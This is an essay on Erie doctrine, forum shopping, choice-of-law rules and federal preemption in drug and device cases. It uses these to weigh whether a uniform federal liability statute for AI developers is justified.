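The Supreme Court first limited the test in *Byrd v. Blue Ridge Rural Electric Cooperative, Inc.* (1958). An injured man sued an electric cooperative for negligence. The cooperative answered that he counted as its employee under the state's workmen's compensation act, which would have limited him to the act's remedies. In state court, a judge would have decided whether he was an employee, but in federal court, juries usually decided disputed facts.

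*Erie and Preemption* (Rensberger 2015) breaks the Court's reasoning in *Byrd* into three questions. The first is whether the state rule is bound up with the rights the state has created. If it is, it applies. If it only concerns how those rights are enforced, a judge asks how much it would affect the outcome, and then weighs that effect against any opposing federal policy. The federal practice of leaving facts to juries prevailed in *Byrd*, so the Court accepted that a case might come out differently in federal court if there was a good enough federal reason.

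The U.S. Supreme Court made the second repair in *Hanna v. Plumer* (1965). An Ohio woman sued in federal court in Massachusetts over a car accident in South Carolina. The driver she blamed had died, so she sued the driver's executor. A copy of the court papers went to the executor's wife at their home, which was enough under the Federal Rules. Massachusetts required either delivery to the executor in person or a notice in the probate registry, within a year of his taking on the estate. That year had ended by the time the courts ruled, so he would win at once under the Massachusetts rule.

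Chief Justice Earl Warren replied that every procedural difference is outcome-determinative in this sense. He thought judges should apply York in light of Erie's two aims, "discouragement of forum-shopping and avoidance of inequitable administration of the laws", and should consider how much the difference mattered when the plaintiff was choosing a court. No plaintiff would choose between state and federal court because of a rule about who may accept the papers at the executor's home. York was different because a plaintiff who knows that one court will dismiss her claim as late, and that the other may hear it, has an overwhelming reason to prefer the second.

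Warren's second reason turned out to matter more. The Supreme Court issues the Federal Rules under the Rules Enabling Act, which forbids rules that "abridge, enlarge or modify any substantive right". Warren held that if a valid Federal Rule covers the point, a federal judge must apply it, whatever the result would be under York. The two aims therefore matter only where no federal rule or statute covers the point and the competing federal practice is judge-made.

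Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed that the executor should lose, but thought that a test based on forum shopping was also too broad, because litigants often choose a federal court for its procedure or because they expect a friendlier judge. He would have asked whether the choice of rule would substantially affect what people do before any lawsuit, in matters the Constitution leaves to the states. He feared that two conflicting systems of law governing the same conduct would make it hard for people to plan their affairs.

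An AI developer that complains about fifty sets of rules makes a point closer to Harlan's than to Warren's. The developer wants to know what it may build and seldom cares which court will hear a dispute. But Harlan worried about two systems governing the same conduct in one state, and he wanted the state's rule to prevail over the federal one.

### A usable test

In Gasperini v. Center for Humanities (1996), the difference affected how much a defendant would pay. New York law required its appeals courts to reduce jury awards that departed materially from reasonable compensation, while federal judges gave juries more leeway. A plaintiff hoping for a large award would therefore prefer federal court. The Supreme Court asked whether ignoring New York's standard would discriminate unfairly or lead a plaintiff to choose federal court. It concluded that the standard applied in federal court too,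 although federal appeals judges would not review awards as closely as New York's appeals courts did.

Either of the two aims can be enough to make a federal court follow state law. The Court joined them with "or" in both Hanna and Gasperini. Walker v. Armco Steel (1980) repeated the facts of Ragan almost exactly. The Court conceded there that the difference in rules might not cause any forum shopping, but it still applied state law because not doing so would have been unfair.

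A difference between two courts' rules supports an argument from forum shopping only if it would lead a party to choose one court over the other and would treat parties in the same position differently. There is no forum shopping if the difference wouldn't affect the party's choice. Even if it would, it is hard to see what is unjust about the shopping unless similar parties are treated differently. For plaintiffs, the difference should be assessed when they file. For defendants, the natural equivalent is when they decide whether to remove the case to federal court.

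The injured chatbot user's case from the earlier example meets both conditions if her claim has expired in State A but not in State B. She will sue in State B, while someone with the same injury who sues in State A gets nothing. State A's chatbot warning law does not meet the first condition, because the duty is the same in every court. But the Court devised its version of the test for two courts in the same state, so using it to compare State A with State B assumes that the same principle holds between states.

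This also narrows premise 1 of the argument for uniform rules, that it is unjust for an outcome to depend on which court hears the case. Since Hanna, the Supreme Court has clearly not considered every such difference unjust. The premise is easier to defend if it covers only differences that meet both conditions.

### Forum shopping that the Court accepts

A federal court may still apply its own rule even when the difference meets both conditions. In Shady Grove v. Allstate (2010), a clinic that had treated a woman injured in a car accident took over her right to insurance benefits. It alleged that Allstate had paid late and owed about $500 in interest under New York law. New York did not allow class actions, in which one plaintiff sues on behalf of many, for penalties set by statute, so the clinic could sue only for its own $500 in state court. Under Rule 23, the Federal Rule on class actions,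 it could seek more than $5 million in federal court for everyone Allstate had paid late. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, quoted by the law firm Paul Weiss, called the suit an "attempt to transform a $500 case into a $5,000,000 award".

The clinic won, even though the difference in rules gave it a very strong reason to choose one court over another. Five justices agreed that Rule 23 entitled it to bring a class action if it met the rule's conditions. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules states cannot limit federal class action suits* (2010) quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's view that a federal procedural rule is valid even if it changes the outcome in a way that encourages forum shopping. He called such shopping "the inevitable (indeed, one might say the intended) result" of uniform federal procedure, as quoted by the law firm Severson. Only four justices, including Scalia, supported the part of his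 opinion on the rule's validity. The fifth, Justice John Paul Stevens, would have given more protection to state procedural rules that define substantive rights, but did not think New York's rule was one of them.

Ginsburg and three other justices dissented. They saw New York's rule as a limit on how much a defendant could owe in a single lawsuit, and would have read Rule 23 narrowly enough to leave the state rule in force.

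In January 2026 the Court went further in the same direction. Delaware requires anyone who sues for medical malpractice to file an affidavit from a medical professional stating reasonable grounds to believe there was negligence. The requirement is meant to prevent frivolous suits, according to Jackson Kelly's *Supreme Court Rejects Affidavit of Merit Requirement to Bring a Medical Malpractice* (2026). Harold Berk sued his doctor and a hospital in federal court and did not produce an affidavit, even after the judge gave him more time. The trial court dismissed the case, and the appeals court affirmed because it considered the requirement substantive.

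The justices heard Berk v. Choy in October 2025 and ruled unanimously for Berk, with Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreeing only in the result (SCOTUSblog, *Berk v. Choy*, 2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett relied on Rule 8, which governs what a complaint must contain and, she wrote, "sets a ceiling" on how much plaintiffs must disclose about the strength of their case (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Holds That State Expert-Affidavit Requirements For Medical Malpractice Claims*, 2026). Delaware demanded more, so its requirement did not apply in federal court. A valid Federal Rule would displace Delaware's requirement even if that requirement was substantive.

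Wilson Elser's *Supreme Court Blocks State Affidavit of Merit Laws in Federal Court* warns that the decision could void many similar requirements and encourage forum shopping. That seems right, because a patient from another state who cannot find a supporting expert now has a good reason to sue a Delaware doctor in federal court. A Delaware patient with the same injury and doctor must sue in state court and file the affidavit. The doctor cannot move the out-of-state patient's case to state court, because removal only goes from state court to federal court. This is very close to the advantage for outsiders over a state's own citizens that Justice Louis Brandeis complained of in Erie.

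Shady Grove and Berk therefore weaken the claim that the Court treats forum shopping as a grave wrong in itself. The Court objects to forum shopping caused by judge-made rules, but tolerates it when the cause is a valid rule that Congress authorised. This somewhat helps supporters of a federal AI statute, since it shows that the Court respects Congress's choices. But in both cases a nationally uniform rule created the difference between state and federal court, because it bound only the federal courts. An AI statute would avoid this problem if it set one duty of care for both state and federal courts, but would give litigants a new reason to shop if it created special procedures for AI lawsuits only in federal court.

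### Is Erie a kind of preemption?

Barrett's word "ceiling" is usually a preemption term, and Rensberger had argued a decade earlier that Erie problems and preemption problems are the same. State law is the starting point in both, and federal law applies only by displacing it. In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), state law required a warning in addition to what federal law required on a drug label. In Cohen, state law required a bond in addition to the federal conditions for a shareholder's suit. Lawyers treat Wyeth as a preemption case and Cohen as an Erie case, but in each a judge has to decide whether the federal rule allows the state to require more.

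Rensberger accepts that a Federal Rule still differs in one way from ordinary preemption. A federal law that preempts a state's injury law displaces it in every court, but a Federal Rule displaces state law only in federal court, because it rests on Congress's power to create and run those courts. He calls the Rule's effect partial preemption.

He also thinks judges should borrow the methods of preemption law by presuming that a Federal Rule does not displace state law in fields the states have traditionally governed, weighing the federal interest, and considering each state's law separately. This approach would explain Gasperini, where the Court declined to apply a Federal Rule on new trials, although Scalia, in dissent, thought the Rule covered the point. New York had adopted its standard partly to contain malpractice insurance premiums, a traditional state concern. Rensberger would have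 decided Shady Grove as Ginsburg did.

Berk is a good test of this argument because it came later and fits the pattern exactly, with an ordinary complaint as X and the affidavit as Y. Malpractice law is as traditional a state field as the one in Gasperini, so Rensberger's presumption would have favoured a narrow reading of Rule 8. He described the question well, but the Court read the rule broadly.

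Rensberger's argument that Erie is a form of preemption doesn't show that Erie supports national AI rules, even though preemption often serves national uniformity. He separates two kinds of uniformity. Preemption can make the law the same across the country, while Erie mainly makes state and federal courts agree within one state. He finds some common ground in the Federal Rules, which were meant to make procedure uniform nationwide, but that uniformity led to forum shopping in Shady Grove and Berk.

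The comparison also fails on the most important point, which is whether litigants can get a different rule by changing courts within a state. Partial preemption leaves one rule for state courts and another for federal courts, so judges have to ask whether litigants will shop between them, while full preemption leaves a single rule for both. The drug company in Wyeth could not have escaped the state's warning duty by changing courts, because the Supreme Court's preemption ruling bound state and federal judges alike. Forum shopping, the central concern in Hanna, is not directly relevant to such cases. Rensberger's argument can therefore help judges interpret a federal AI statute, but it gives Congress no reason to pass one.

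If Congress passed an AI statute without saying whether states could add to the federal duties, a great deal would depend on how judges read it. In Cohen, the Court treated a Federal Rule's silence about bonds as leaving room for New Jersey's requirement. In Burlington Northern v. Woods (1987), it held that a federal rule allowing penalties for frivolous appeals left no room for Alabama's automatic ten percent penalty on defendants who appealed a money judgment and lost. Rensberger finds no consistent principle in the opinions that would tell a judge which example to follow. Courts would have to decide the question one state law at a time, and premise 4, that a single federal rule would end the differences, would depend on their answers.

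## Klaxon and Ferens v. John Deere: differences between states that the Court left in place

*Erie* did not settle which state's law a federal judge should apply when a dispute involves several states. In *Klaxon Co. v. Stentor Electric Mfg. Co.* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court required federal judges to follow the choice-of-law rules of the state where they sat, even if those rules differed from state to state. The alternative was for federal judges to create a single choice-of-law rule for the whole country.

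### Interest on a $100,000 verdict

In 1918 Stentor, a New York corporation, transferred its whole business to Klaxon, a Delaware corporation. Klaxon promised to use its best efforts to make and sell certain patented devices and to give Stentor a share of the profits. The companies signed the contract in New York. In 1929 Stentor sued in the federal court in Delaware, alleging that Klaxon had not used its best efforts, and ten years later a jury awarded Stentor $100,000.

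Stentor then asked for six percent interest from the day it had sued, about $60,000 more, under a New York statute that required such interest in contract cases. The trial judge added it and the appeals court agreed, reasoning that damages for a broken contract depend on the law of the place of performance, which was New York. The appeals court called this "undoubtedly the better view" but cited no Delaware decision or statute.

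The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Stanley Reed wrote that federal judges could not develop their own choice-of-law rules, just as they could not develop their own law of negligence. The federal court in Delaware had to treat the interest as a Delaware state court would. Otherwise Stentor might collect $60,000 in one Delaware courthouse that it could not collect in another, only because the two companies were citizens of different states.

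Reed acknowledged that federal courts in different states might now disagree. He attributed any such lack of uniformity to "our federal system", which leaves each state free to pursue policies that differ from its neighbours'. He added that it "is not for the federal courts to thwart such local policies".

He could not have avoided that cost by wording the rule more cleverly. If Delaware and New York courts would choose different laws for the same contract, these three things cannot all be true:

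- Federal courts choose the same law as the state courts around them.
- Federal courts in Delaware and New York choose the same law as each other.
- Delaware and New York keep their own choice-of-law rules.

In Klaxon the Court gave up agreement among federal courts on which state's law to apply. A judge-made rule for federal courts alone would have made them agree, but federal and state courts in Delaware could then have chosen different laws, the kind of split that the taxicab company exploited in Kentucky. Only a national rule that also bound state judges could make federal and state courts agree everywhere.

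Scholars disagree about what Klaxon would have meant for Harry Tompkins, who sued in New York over an accident in Pennsylvania. Zachary Clopton's *Horizontal Choice of Law in Federal Court* cites the historian Edward Purcell for the view that a rule like Klaxon's would probably have led the court to apply New York common law, under which Tompkins might have won. Doernberg's account suggests that Pennsylvania law would have applied, because New York courts then followed the law of the place of injury.

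### Three ways to choose a state's law

The older place-of-injury rule leaves little room for forum shopping over liability if every state follows it, but where a traveler is injured can be a matter of chance. Juenger, in *Choice of Law in Interstate Torts*, recounts Babcock v. Jackson (1963), the New York decision that began the move away from the rule. A New York driver had injured a New York passenger in Ontario, where a statute prevented guests in a car from suing the driver. The passenger would have recovered nothing under the place-of-injury rule, but the court applied New York law and let her recover.

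The most-significant-relationship test comes from the Second Restatement of Conflict of Laws, a 1971 summary by the American Law Institute. A judge lists each state's connections to the dispute, such as where the injury and the careless act occurred, where the parties have their homes, and where any relationship between them is centred. The judge then weighs those connections in light of each state's policies, and may choose different states' laws for different issues. This flexibility helps in a case like Babcock, but it also means two conscientious judges can reach different answers.

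The law professor Brainerd Currie developed governmental interest analysis, which starts from the purposes of the competing laws. If the Ontario statute was meant to protect Ontario drivers and their insurers from collusive claims, Ontario has no interest in applying it when the driver, passenger and insurer all come from New York. Currie called this a false conflict because only New York has a stake in the issue. In a true conflict, where both places have a stake, he thought the court should apply its own state's law, which makes the result depend directly on where the plaintiff sued.

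Courts mix these methods. According to Reppy, many courts that claim to follow the Second Restatement add Currie's idea of a false conflict. If both parties live in the same state and the issue is who should bear a loss, rather than how people should behave, these courts apply that state's law. Symeonides (2024), in *Plaintiff's Choice of Law in Cross-Border Tort Conflicts*, reports that more than forty US jurisdictions have abandoned the place-of-injury rule.

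A difference between two states' laws therefore makes the outcome depend on the court only if the plaintiff can sue in both states and the two courts would either select different laws or apply different procedures, including time limits.

When the Court decided Klaxon, most states still applied the law of the place of injury in accident cases, so having federal courts follow the states' choice-of-law rules seemed to do little harm. In *The Changing Choice-of-Law Process and the Federal Courts* (1963), Cavers described "a major change" in how courts chose which law to apply. As the states' methods diverged, plaintiffs could gain more by choosing where to sue.

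The Supreme Court nevertheless reaffirmed Klaxon in Day & Zimmermann v. Challoner (1975), on facts that made the rule look absurd. An artillery shell had exploded too early in Cambodia, killing one person and injuring another, and its American maker faced suit in a Texas federal court. Texas still followed the law of the place of injury, which meant Cambodian law. The appeals court refused to apply it because Cambodia had no stake in the case. The justices held that a federal judge in Texas had to apply whatever law a Texas state judge would apply.

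### Ferens and the Mississippi time limit

In 1948, Congress allowed federal courts to transfer a case to a more convenient federal court, including one in another state. The Supreme Court first decided whether such a transfer changes the governing state law in *Van Dusen v. Barrack* (1964). An airliner had crashed into Boston Harbor, leading to more than 100 suits in Massachusetts and at least 40 in Pennsylvania. The defendants wanted to move the Pennsylvania suits to Massachusetts. The Court held that a transfer requested by defendants does not change the governing state law, so if the cases moved, the Massachusetts judge would have to apply the state law that the Pennsylvania federal court would have applied.

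In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ferens v. John Deere Co.* (1990), the plaintiffs requested the transfer. Albert Ferens lost his right hand on his Pennsylvania farm, allegedly when his combine harvester caught it. Pennsylvania allowed two years to bring an injury claim, and he missed the deadline. In the third year, he and his wife sued Deere, the manufacturer, in a Pennsylvania federal court for breach of contract and warranty, claims that had a longer deadline. They also filed their injury claims in a federal court in Mississippi, where Deere did business.

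A Mississippi court would have used Pennsylvania law to decide whether Deere was liable, but Mississippi's six-year limit to decide whether the Ferenses had sued in time. Under Klaxon, the federal court there had to do the same. Mississippi had a borrowing statute, which makes a court adopt another state's time limit in some cases, but the state's courts had held that it did not help defendants who, like Deere, were already resident in Mississippi before the claim arose.

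The Ferenses then asked the Mississippi court to transfer the case to Pennsylvania. They pointed out that they lived in Pennsylvania, that the accident had happened there and that Mississippi had no witnesses, documents or connection to the claim. Deere did not object, and the court transferred the case. At oral argument later, a justice asked whether they had filed in Mississippi because of its time limit, and their lawyer replied, "There is no question about that" (*Official Transcript*).

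The Pennsylvania judge applied the two-year limit and dismissed the injury claims. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four, holding that Mississippi's limit still applied after the transfer. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that Deere had lost very little, because the Ferenses could have stayed in Mississippi and used the same limit. The transfer deprived Deere only of the chance to make them litigate far from home. Kennedy also pointed out that diversity jurisdiction had not created the choice between the two states, since state courts in both could have heard the claim and each would have applied its own time limit. He wrote that under Erie, federal courts "had to replicate" such opportunities for forum shopping.

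Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, pointed out that the injury claims were barred in Pennsylvania state court but could now proceed in federal court there. In his view, the Ferenses had used Mississippi only as a "way station" to a Pennsylvania federal court, and so had achieved exactly what Klaxon was supposed to prevent. He thought they should have had to choose between suing in Mississippi under Mississippi law and suing in Pennsylvania under Pennsylvania law.

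Scalia seems to have the better argument about Erie, since the majority did allow two courts in one state to reach different outcomes. Kennedy's practical point is also fair, because Scalia's rule would have kept a trial about a Pennsylvania accident in Mississippi. Both sides, however, took for granted that the Ferenses could sue in Mississippi to get its six-year limit, and the dissent objected only to their taking that limit back to Pennsylvania. On remand, the appeals court reversed the dismissal, in *Ferens v. Deere & Company* (1990).

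### Keeton and the last state still open

Kathy Keeton, a New York resident who had worked as an executive at Penthouse, sued Hustler magazine and its publisher for libel in New Hampshire in October 1980 over five issues from 1975 and 1976. An Ohio court had already dismissed a libel claim of hers as too late. She chose New Hampshire because, according to the state supreme court's *Keeton v. Hustler Magazine, Inc.* (1988), her claim had expired in every other state. New Hampshire allowed six years. Hustler sold only about one percent of its copies there, but under the rule that a magazine issue is a single publication, she could recover in one suit for the harm from copies sold across the country.

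In Keeton v. Hustler (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the federal court in New Hampshire could hear Kathy Keeton's suit against the magazine. Justice William Rehnquist saw nothing unusual in her search for a state with a long time limit, since countless plaintiffs look for favourable rules or sympathetic local people. The justices left open whether it would be unfair for New Hampshire to apply its long limit to the whole claim, as the First Circuit observed in *Kathy Keeton v. Hustler Magazine, Inc., and Larry C. Flynt*. A jury awarded her $2 million in 1986. Two years later, New Hampshire's highest court approved applying the six-year limit to all her losses, including those in states where she could no longer sue.

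David Souter, who was then on the New Hampshire court and joined the U.S. Supreme Court in 1990, dissented in *Keeton v. Hustler Magazine, Inc.* He accepted that a state may use its own procedure to keep trials manageable, but thought it made no sense to treat a time limit like a rule about taking depositions. The limit was the difference between "two million dollars and zero". He argued that New Hampshire had almost no interest in a dispute between a New Yorker and a publisher based first in Ohio and later in California, and that those states' shorter limits deserved more weight.

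The cases of Keeton and the Ferenses meet both conditions drawn from Hanna's two aims, because the difference in time limits determined where they sued and would have treated similar people differently. A Pennsylvania farmer who sued just as late, but whose harvester came from a firm that did no business in Mississippi, would have got nothing. Anyone who thinks that unjust has a reasonable complaint about horizontal forum shopping, even though the Supreme Court allowed it.

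### How far a plaintiff can shop

Personal jurisdiction, a court's power over a particular defendant, is the main limit on forum shopping. Courts in a company's home state can usually hear any claim against it. In other states, the claim must normally arise from or relate to what the company does there. In Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court (2017), 86 Californians and 592 people from other states sued a drug maker in California. The Supreme Court held that the California courts could not hear the nonresidents' claims, because those plaintiffs had not bought the drug, taken it or suffered harm from it in California. The company's large sales of the drug to Californians did not connect the nonresidents' claims to the state.

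The Court reached the opposite result in Ford v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court (2021), allowing suits against Ford in Montana and Minnesota over cars that had crashed there. Ford had first sold the cars elsewhere, but it sold and serviced the same models in both states. The Court noted that these plaintiffs, unlike those in Bristol-Myers Squibb, were not forum shopping.

These decisions would probably bar the Mississippi suit in Ferens today, because the Pennsylvania accident was unrelated to Deere's business in Mississippi. They leave more room for suits against a company that reaches the public in every state at once. The federal district court in New Hampshire, relying on Keeton, held that the makers of a nationally broadcast programme had exposed themselves to suit in any state.

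A state may also be able to make companies consent in advance to being sued there. Pennsylvania requires out-of-state companies that register to do business there to accept suits on any subject. In Mallory v. Norfolk Southern (2023), a Virginian blamed his cancer on railroad work in Ohio and Virginia and sued in Pennsylvania. Five justices held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process did not prevent this, though one of them, Justice Samuel Alito, suspected that the dormant Commerce Clause might. Mallory sued under a federal statute on railroad injuries, so the same rule of liability would have applied in Virginia. He still had reasons to prefer a distant court, even with a uniform federal rule.

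The Constitution also limits which law a court can apply, but only loosely. In Allstate v. Hague (1981), a Wisconsin man had died in a Wisconsin road accident. His widow later moved to Minnesota and sued his insurer there, because Minnesota would let her add together the $15,000 of cover on each of three cars. The Supreme Court allowed Minnesota to apply its own law. The justices in the majority found the choice neither arbitrary nor fundamentally unfair, because the man had worked in Minnesota, the insurer did business there and the widow now lived there.

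In Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts (1985), Kansas courts had applied Kansas law to the claims of about 28,000 owners of gas royalties, although 97 percent of them had no apparent connection to the state apart from the lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that Kansas could not do this where its law conflicted with that of a state that had a real connection. The plaintiffs' evident wish for Kansas law did not make up for the missing connection. This restriction does not apply to time limits for filing suit. As the Court noted in Ferens, its decision in Sun Oil v. Wortman (1988) let a state apply its own time limit to a claim under another state's law.

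Parties to a contract can settle much of this beforehand by naming a court, a governing law or both. *The State Whose Law Is Selected* (Roosevelt, 2025) reports that agreements on the governing law are now almost universally accepted, although courts still restrict them to prevent oppression or protect a state's policies. In Atlantic Marine v. U.S. District Court (2013), the Supreme Court said that federal courts should enforce a valid agreement on the court in all but exceptional cases. It added that if a plaintiff sues elsewhere in breach of the agreement, that state's choice-of-law rules do not carry over after a transfer, which is an exception to Van Dusen and Ferens. A clause naming the court can prevent forum shopping after a dispute begins, but it may also give the company that drafted the contract its preferred court from the start. It normally does not bind injured people who were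 not parties to the contract.

States can close gaps between their laws themselves. Souter counted borrowing statutes in some 35 states, though their terms varied widely. New Hampshire also cut its time limit for libel claims to three years in 1981, too late to affect Keeton's suit.

### Was Klaxon a mistake?

In 1954 the Harvard law professor Henry Hart criticised Klaxon for encouraging people to shop between states, and proposed federal choice-of-law rules to fix this. Clopton reports that generations of scholars have repeated the complaint. Borchers's mock dissent in Erie belongs to the same tradition.

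The criticism is persuasive where a court favours its own state's law. A federal judge might be more neutral between Minnesota and Wisconsin than a Minnesota judge, and a single rule would make it easier for people to predict which law applied to them. Klaxon instead requires the federal judge to copy any preference the state's courts have for their own law. In his Ferens dissent, Scalia called the states' approaches to choice of law "kaleidoscopic" and cited a treatise that listed ten separate theories in use, but he still supported Klaxon.

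Klaxon's defenders reply that a choice-of-law rule is state policy. When a New York court decides to protect New York passengers hurt abroad, it is deciding how far New York's protection should reach. They also worry about giving federal judges new power to make law without Congress. Clopton notes that Currie and Cavers admitted the case for Klaxon is weaker when the state where the plaintiff sued has no interest in the dispute, as in Keeton. Even then, he notes, they preferred Klaxon to a new body of federal common law.

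Bankruptcy offers some evidence for their side. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Klaxon applies in bankruptcy cases, and the one covering California uses a federal approach modelled on the Second Restatement. Clopton warns that a company facing many injury claims might therefore change which state's law governs them by filing for bankruptcy. If federal choice-of-law rules covered only some cases, companies would have a new opportunity to forum-shop, much as they did under the general law before Erie.

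Congress could avoid that problem with a choice-of-law statute that bound state and federal courts alike, but it has not passed one. Clopton points out that earlier proposals on disasters with many victims included choice-of-law rules, but Congress left them out of the statute it passed in 2002. States could also converge voluntarily. Roosevelt and Jones argued in *What a Third Restatement of Conflict of Laws Can Do* (2016) that American law had developed enough to justify a new restatement. The American Law Institute's members approved draft material on injury claims in 2023, but the restatement was still unfinished in July 2026, when *The ALI Reporter* (2026) listed it alongside a separate project on civil liability for AI.

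Symeonides would let victims of certain cross-border injuries choose between the law of the state where the defendant acted and the law of the state where the injury occurred. The proposal openly favours plaintiffs, but if every state adopted it, victims would have the same choice of law in every court. They would then have less reason to shop for a court, even though the states' laws would still differ.

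### The effect on premise 2

Premise 2 is that the Supreme Court thought court-dependent outcomes a serious enough problem to overrule Swift. Brandeis's reliance on the Constitution had already weakened this premise, and Klaxon narrows it further. Three years after Erie, the Court read that decision as requiring "uniformity within a state" and accepted that outcomes would vary between states. It kept to that reading in 1975 and again in Ferens, after the states' choice-of-law rules had diverged and the drawbacks had become obvious. At most, then, Erie is authority against different outcomes in state and federal courts in the same state.

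A supporter of uniform AI rules can fairly reply that Reed's warning against thwarting local policies, like Erie, applied to federal judges and not to Congress. But the supporter then has to show, without relying on Erie, that differences between states are unjust.

Even a successful argument of that kind might justify only a federal choice-of-law statute. If Congress specified which state's law and time limit apply to an injury, Ohio and Texas could keep different duties for AI developers, and a plaintiff could no longer change which duties apply by choosing a different court. A supporter of replacing the duties themselves needs another reason, such as the cost to a developer of complying with both.

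## Drug, device and pesticide cases: when a federal safety rule displaces state injury law

Makers of drugs, medical devices and pesticides have complained for decades about selling one product under fifty states' injury laws. A drug carries the same label in Vermont and Texas, and a federal agency has usually approved the wording. If a Vermont jury finds the label inadequate, the company must pay damages for using words the agency accepted. An AI developer that offers one chatbot nationwide could make a similar complaint, but without an agency approval to cite. The Supreme Court has barred some state injury claims against these manufacturers and allowed others, usually depending on what a federal agency had already decided.

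### An amputated arm and a burst catheter

In April 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic in Vermont with a migraine. A physician assistant gave her Phenergan, Wyeth's brand-name drug for nausea, by "IV push", injecting it directly into a vein. The drug got into an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her hand and then her forearm. Adding the drug to a saline drip would have been much safer, because a drip does not flow properly if the needle has entered an artery. Levine sued Wyeth. Phenergan's label mentioned the danger of gangrene, but the jury decided the label did not warn adequately about the push method. The jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the trial judge reduced because she had already settled with the clinic.

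Wyeth argued that Vermont could not demand a stronger warning, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the label. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–3 in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Justice John Paul Stevens pointed to an FDA regulation that lets a manufacturer strengthen a warning before the agency approves the change. Levine had shown that at least 20 earlier injections had led to amputations, so Wyeth had grounds to strengthen its warning under that regulation. The Court would have found it impossible for Wyeth to obey both federal and Vermont law only if there were "clear evidence" that the FDA would have refused the change. In 2019 the Court added that a judge, not a jury, decides whether such evidence exists.

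Stevens also relied on the fact that Congress barred states in 1976 from adding to certain federal requirements for medical devices but never did so for prescription drugs. The FDA had announced in 2006 that its approval of a drug label set both a minimum and a maximum standard. Stevens gave that no weight because the agency had reversed its long-held view without letting the states comment. Justice Clarence Thomas cast the sixth vote but objected to courts ever setting aside state law for obstructing federal purposes that are not in the text of a statute.

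A year earlier the Court had applied the 1976 clause to a heart patient's lawsuit. Charles Riegel's doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter in 1996 to widen a coronary artery. The label advised against using it in arteries as calcified as Riegel's and gave a maximum pressure of eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it to ten, and it burst on the fifth inflation. Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York common law, but the trial judge dismissed the claims about the catheter's design and label, so no jury assessed damages for his injuries.

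The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by eight votes to one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*. Under the 1976 statute, no state may impose a safety requirement on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" a federal one. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008) proceeds in two steps:

1. The federal government had set requirements for this particular catheter. The FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application for premarket approval and weighs the device's likely benefits against its risks. Once it approves a device, the maker needs permission for any change to the design, manufacture or label that would affect safety.
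2. New York's common-law duties were also "requirements", because a jury that awards damages has found that the maker broke a legal duty. They demanded something more than the FDA had, so the statute displaced them.

Most new devices never go through premarket approval. The FDA can instead clear a device for sale because it is substantially equivalent to an older one, and in Medtronic v. Lohr (1996) the Court let an injury suit over such a device proceed. Scalia later explained that premarket approval was different because it "is federal safety review". In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices as equivalents and gave premarket approval to 32, so the bar on injury suits covered about one percent of that year's total. Even for those devices, a state may award damages if the maker broke the FDA's rules.

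Stevens voted with Scalia but disagreed with his account of what Congress had wanted. By 1976 thirteen states had device statutes, and California required its own approval before sale. Stevens thought Congress had mainly been worried about conflicts between state regulators. He found no sign that it meant to end injury suits, but he joined the result because the word "requirement" covered them. Similarly, a clause written to stop state legislatures from imposing AI "requirements" might also unintentionally end the claims of people injured by a chatbot, unless Congress added a clear saving clause.

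The choice of court made no difference to the preemption question in either case.

### The pharmacist's choice

A national rule can still produce arbitrary results. The FDA approved metoclopramide, a drug for digestive problems, in 1980 under the brand name Reglan, and generic versions followed five years later. According to the Global Health and Human Rights Database, evidence built up that long-term use could cause tardive dyskinesia, a severe neurological disorder. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy developed the disorder and sued the makers of the generic versions for failing to warn them. Their doctors had prescribed Reglan, but their pharmacists had substituted the generic, as state law allowed.

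Federal law requires a generic drug to carry the same label as the brand-name original, so its maker cannot strengthen a warning on its own, as Wyeth could have. In PLIVA v. Mensing (2011), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that generic makers could not have obeyed both federal law and state laws requiring a stronger warning, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2011). The women who had sued over generic Reglan therefore lost their claims, although patients who had taken the brand-name drug could still sue.

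The ABA Journal's *Patients Injured by Generic Drugs Can't Sue over Labels, Supreme Court Says* quotes Thomas's majority opinion, which admitted that the distinction "makes little sense" from the women's point of view. He still thought it followed from the federal rules. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that a patient's remedy now "turns solely on the happenstance of whether her pharmacist filled her prescription" with the brand-name or generic version. Two years later the Court also barred claims that a generic drug's design was defective, where the maker could have escaped liability only by changing the label or leaving the market. Karen Bartlett, a New Hampshire woman, lost a jury award of about $21 million as a result.

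Federal law can make the outcome of an injury suit depend on whether the pharmacist dispensed the brand-name or generic version of a drug, and the plaintiff cannot avoid this by choosing another court. But people usually object to forum shopping because it makes the outcome depend on something irrelevant to the injury, and the pharmacist's choice of version is no more relevant than a plaintiff's choice of courthouse. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic makers strengthen their own warnings, which could have reduced the problem, but it withdrew the proposal in 2018.

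The ruling did not remove the differences between states. A California appeals court had held in 2008 that Wyeth, the maker of Reglan, owed a duty of care even to patients who took the generic, because their doctors foreseeably relied on Wyeth's information. Most courts had refused to hold a brand-name company liable for a competitor's product (Laney (2012), *Compensation for Generic Drugs Consumers*). In Iowa, a patient who had taken only the generic sued both kinds of manufacturer, and the trial judge dismissed all her claims (Justia's *Huck v. Wyeth, Inc* (2014)). The state's highest court agreed that she could not sue the brand-name makers.

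Mensing made this old disagreement matter more because the brand-name company was now often the only manufacturer left to sue. A user of a generic drug had good reason to sue in California if she could bring her case there and persuade the court to apply California law. The states still decided who else might be liable for the label, even though Congress and the FDA had made it uniform.

### Roundup and the clause headed "Uniformity"

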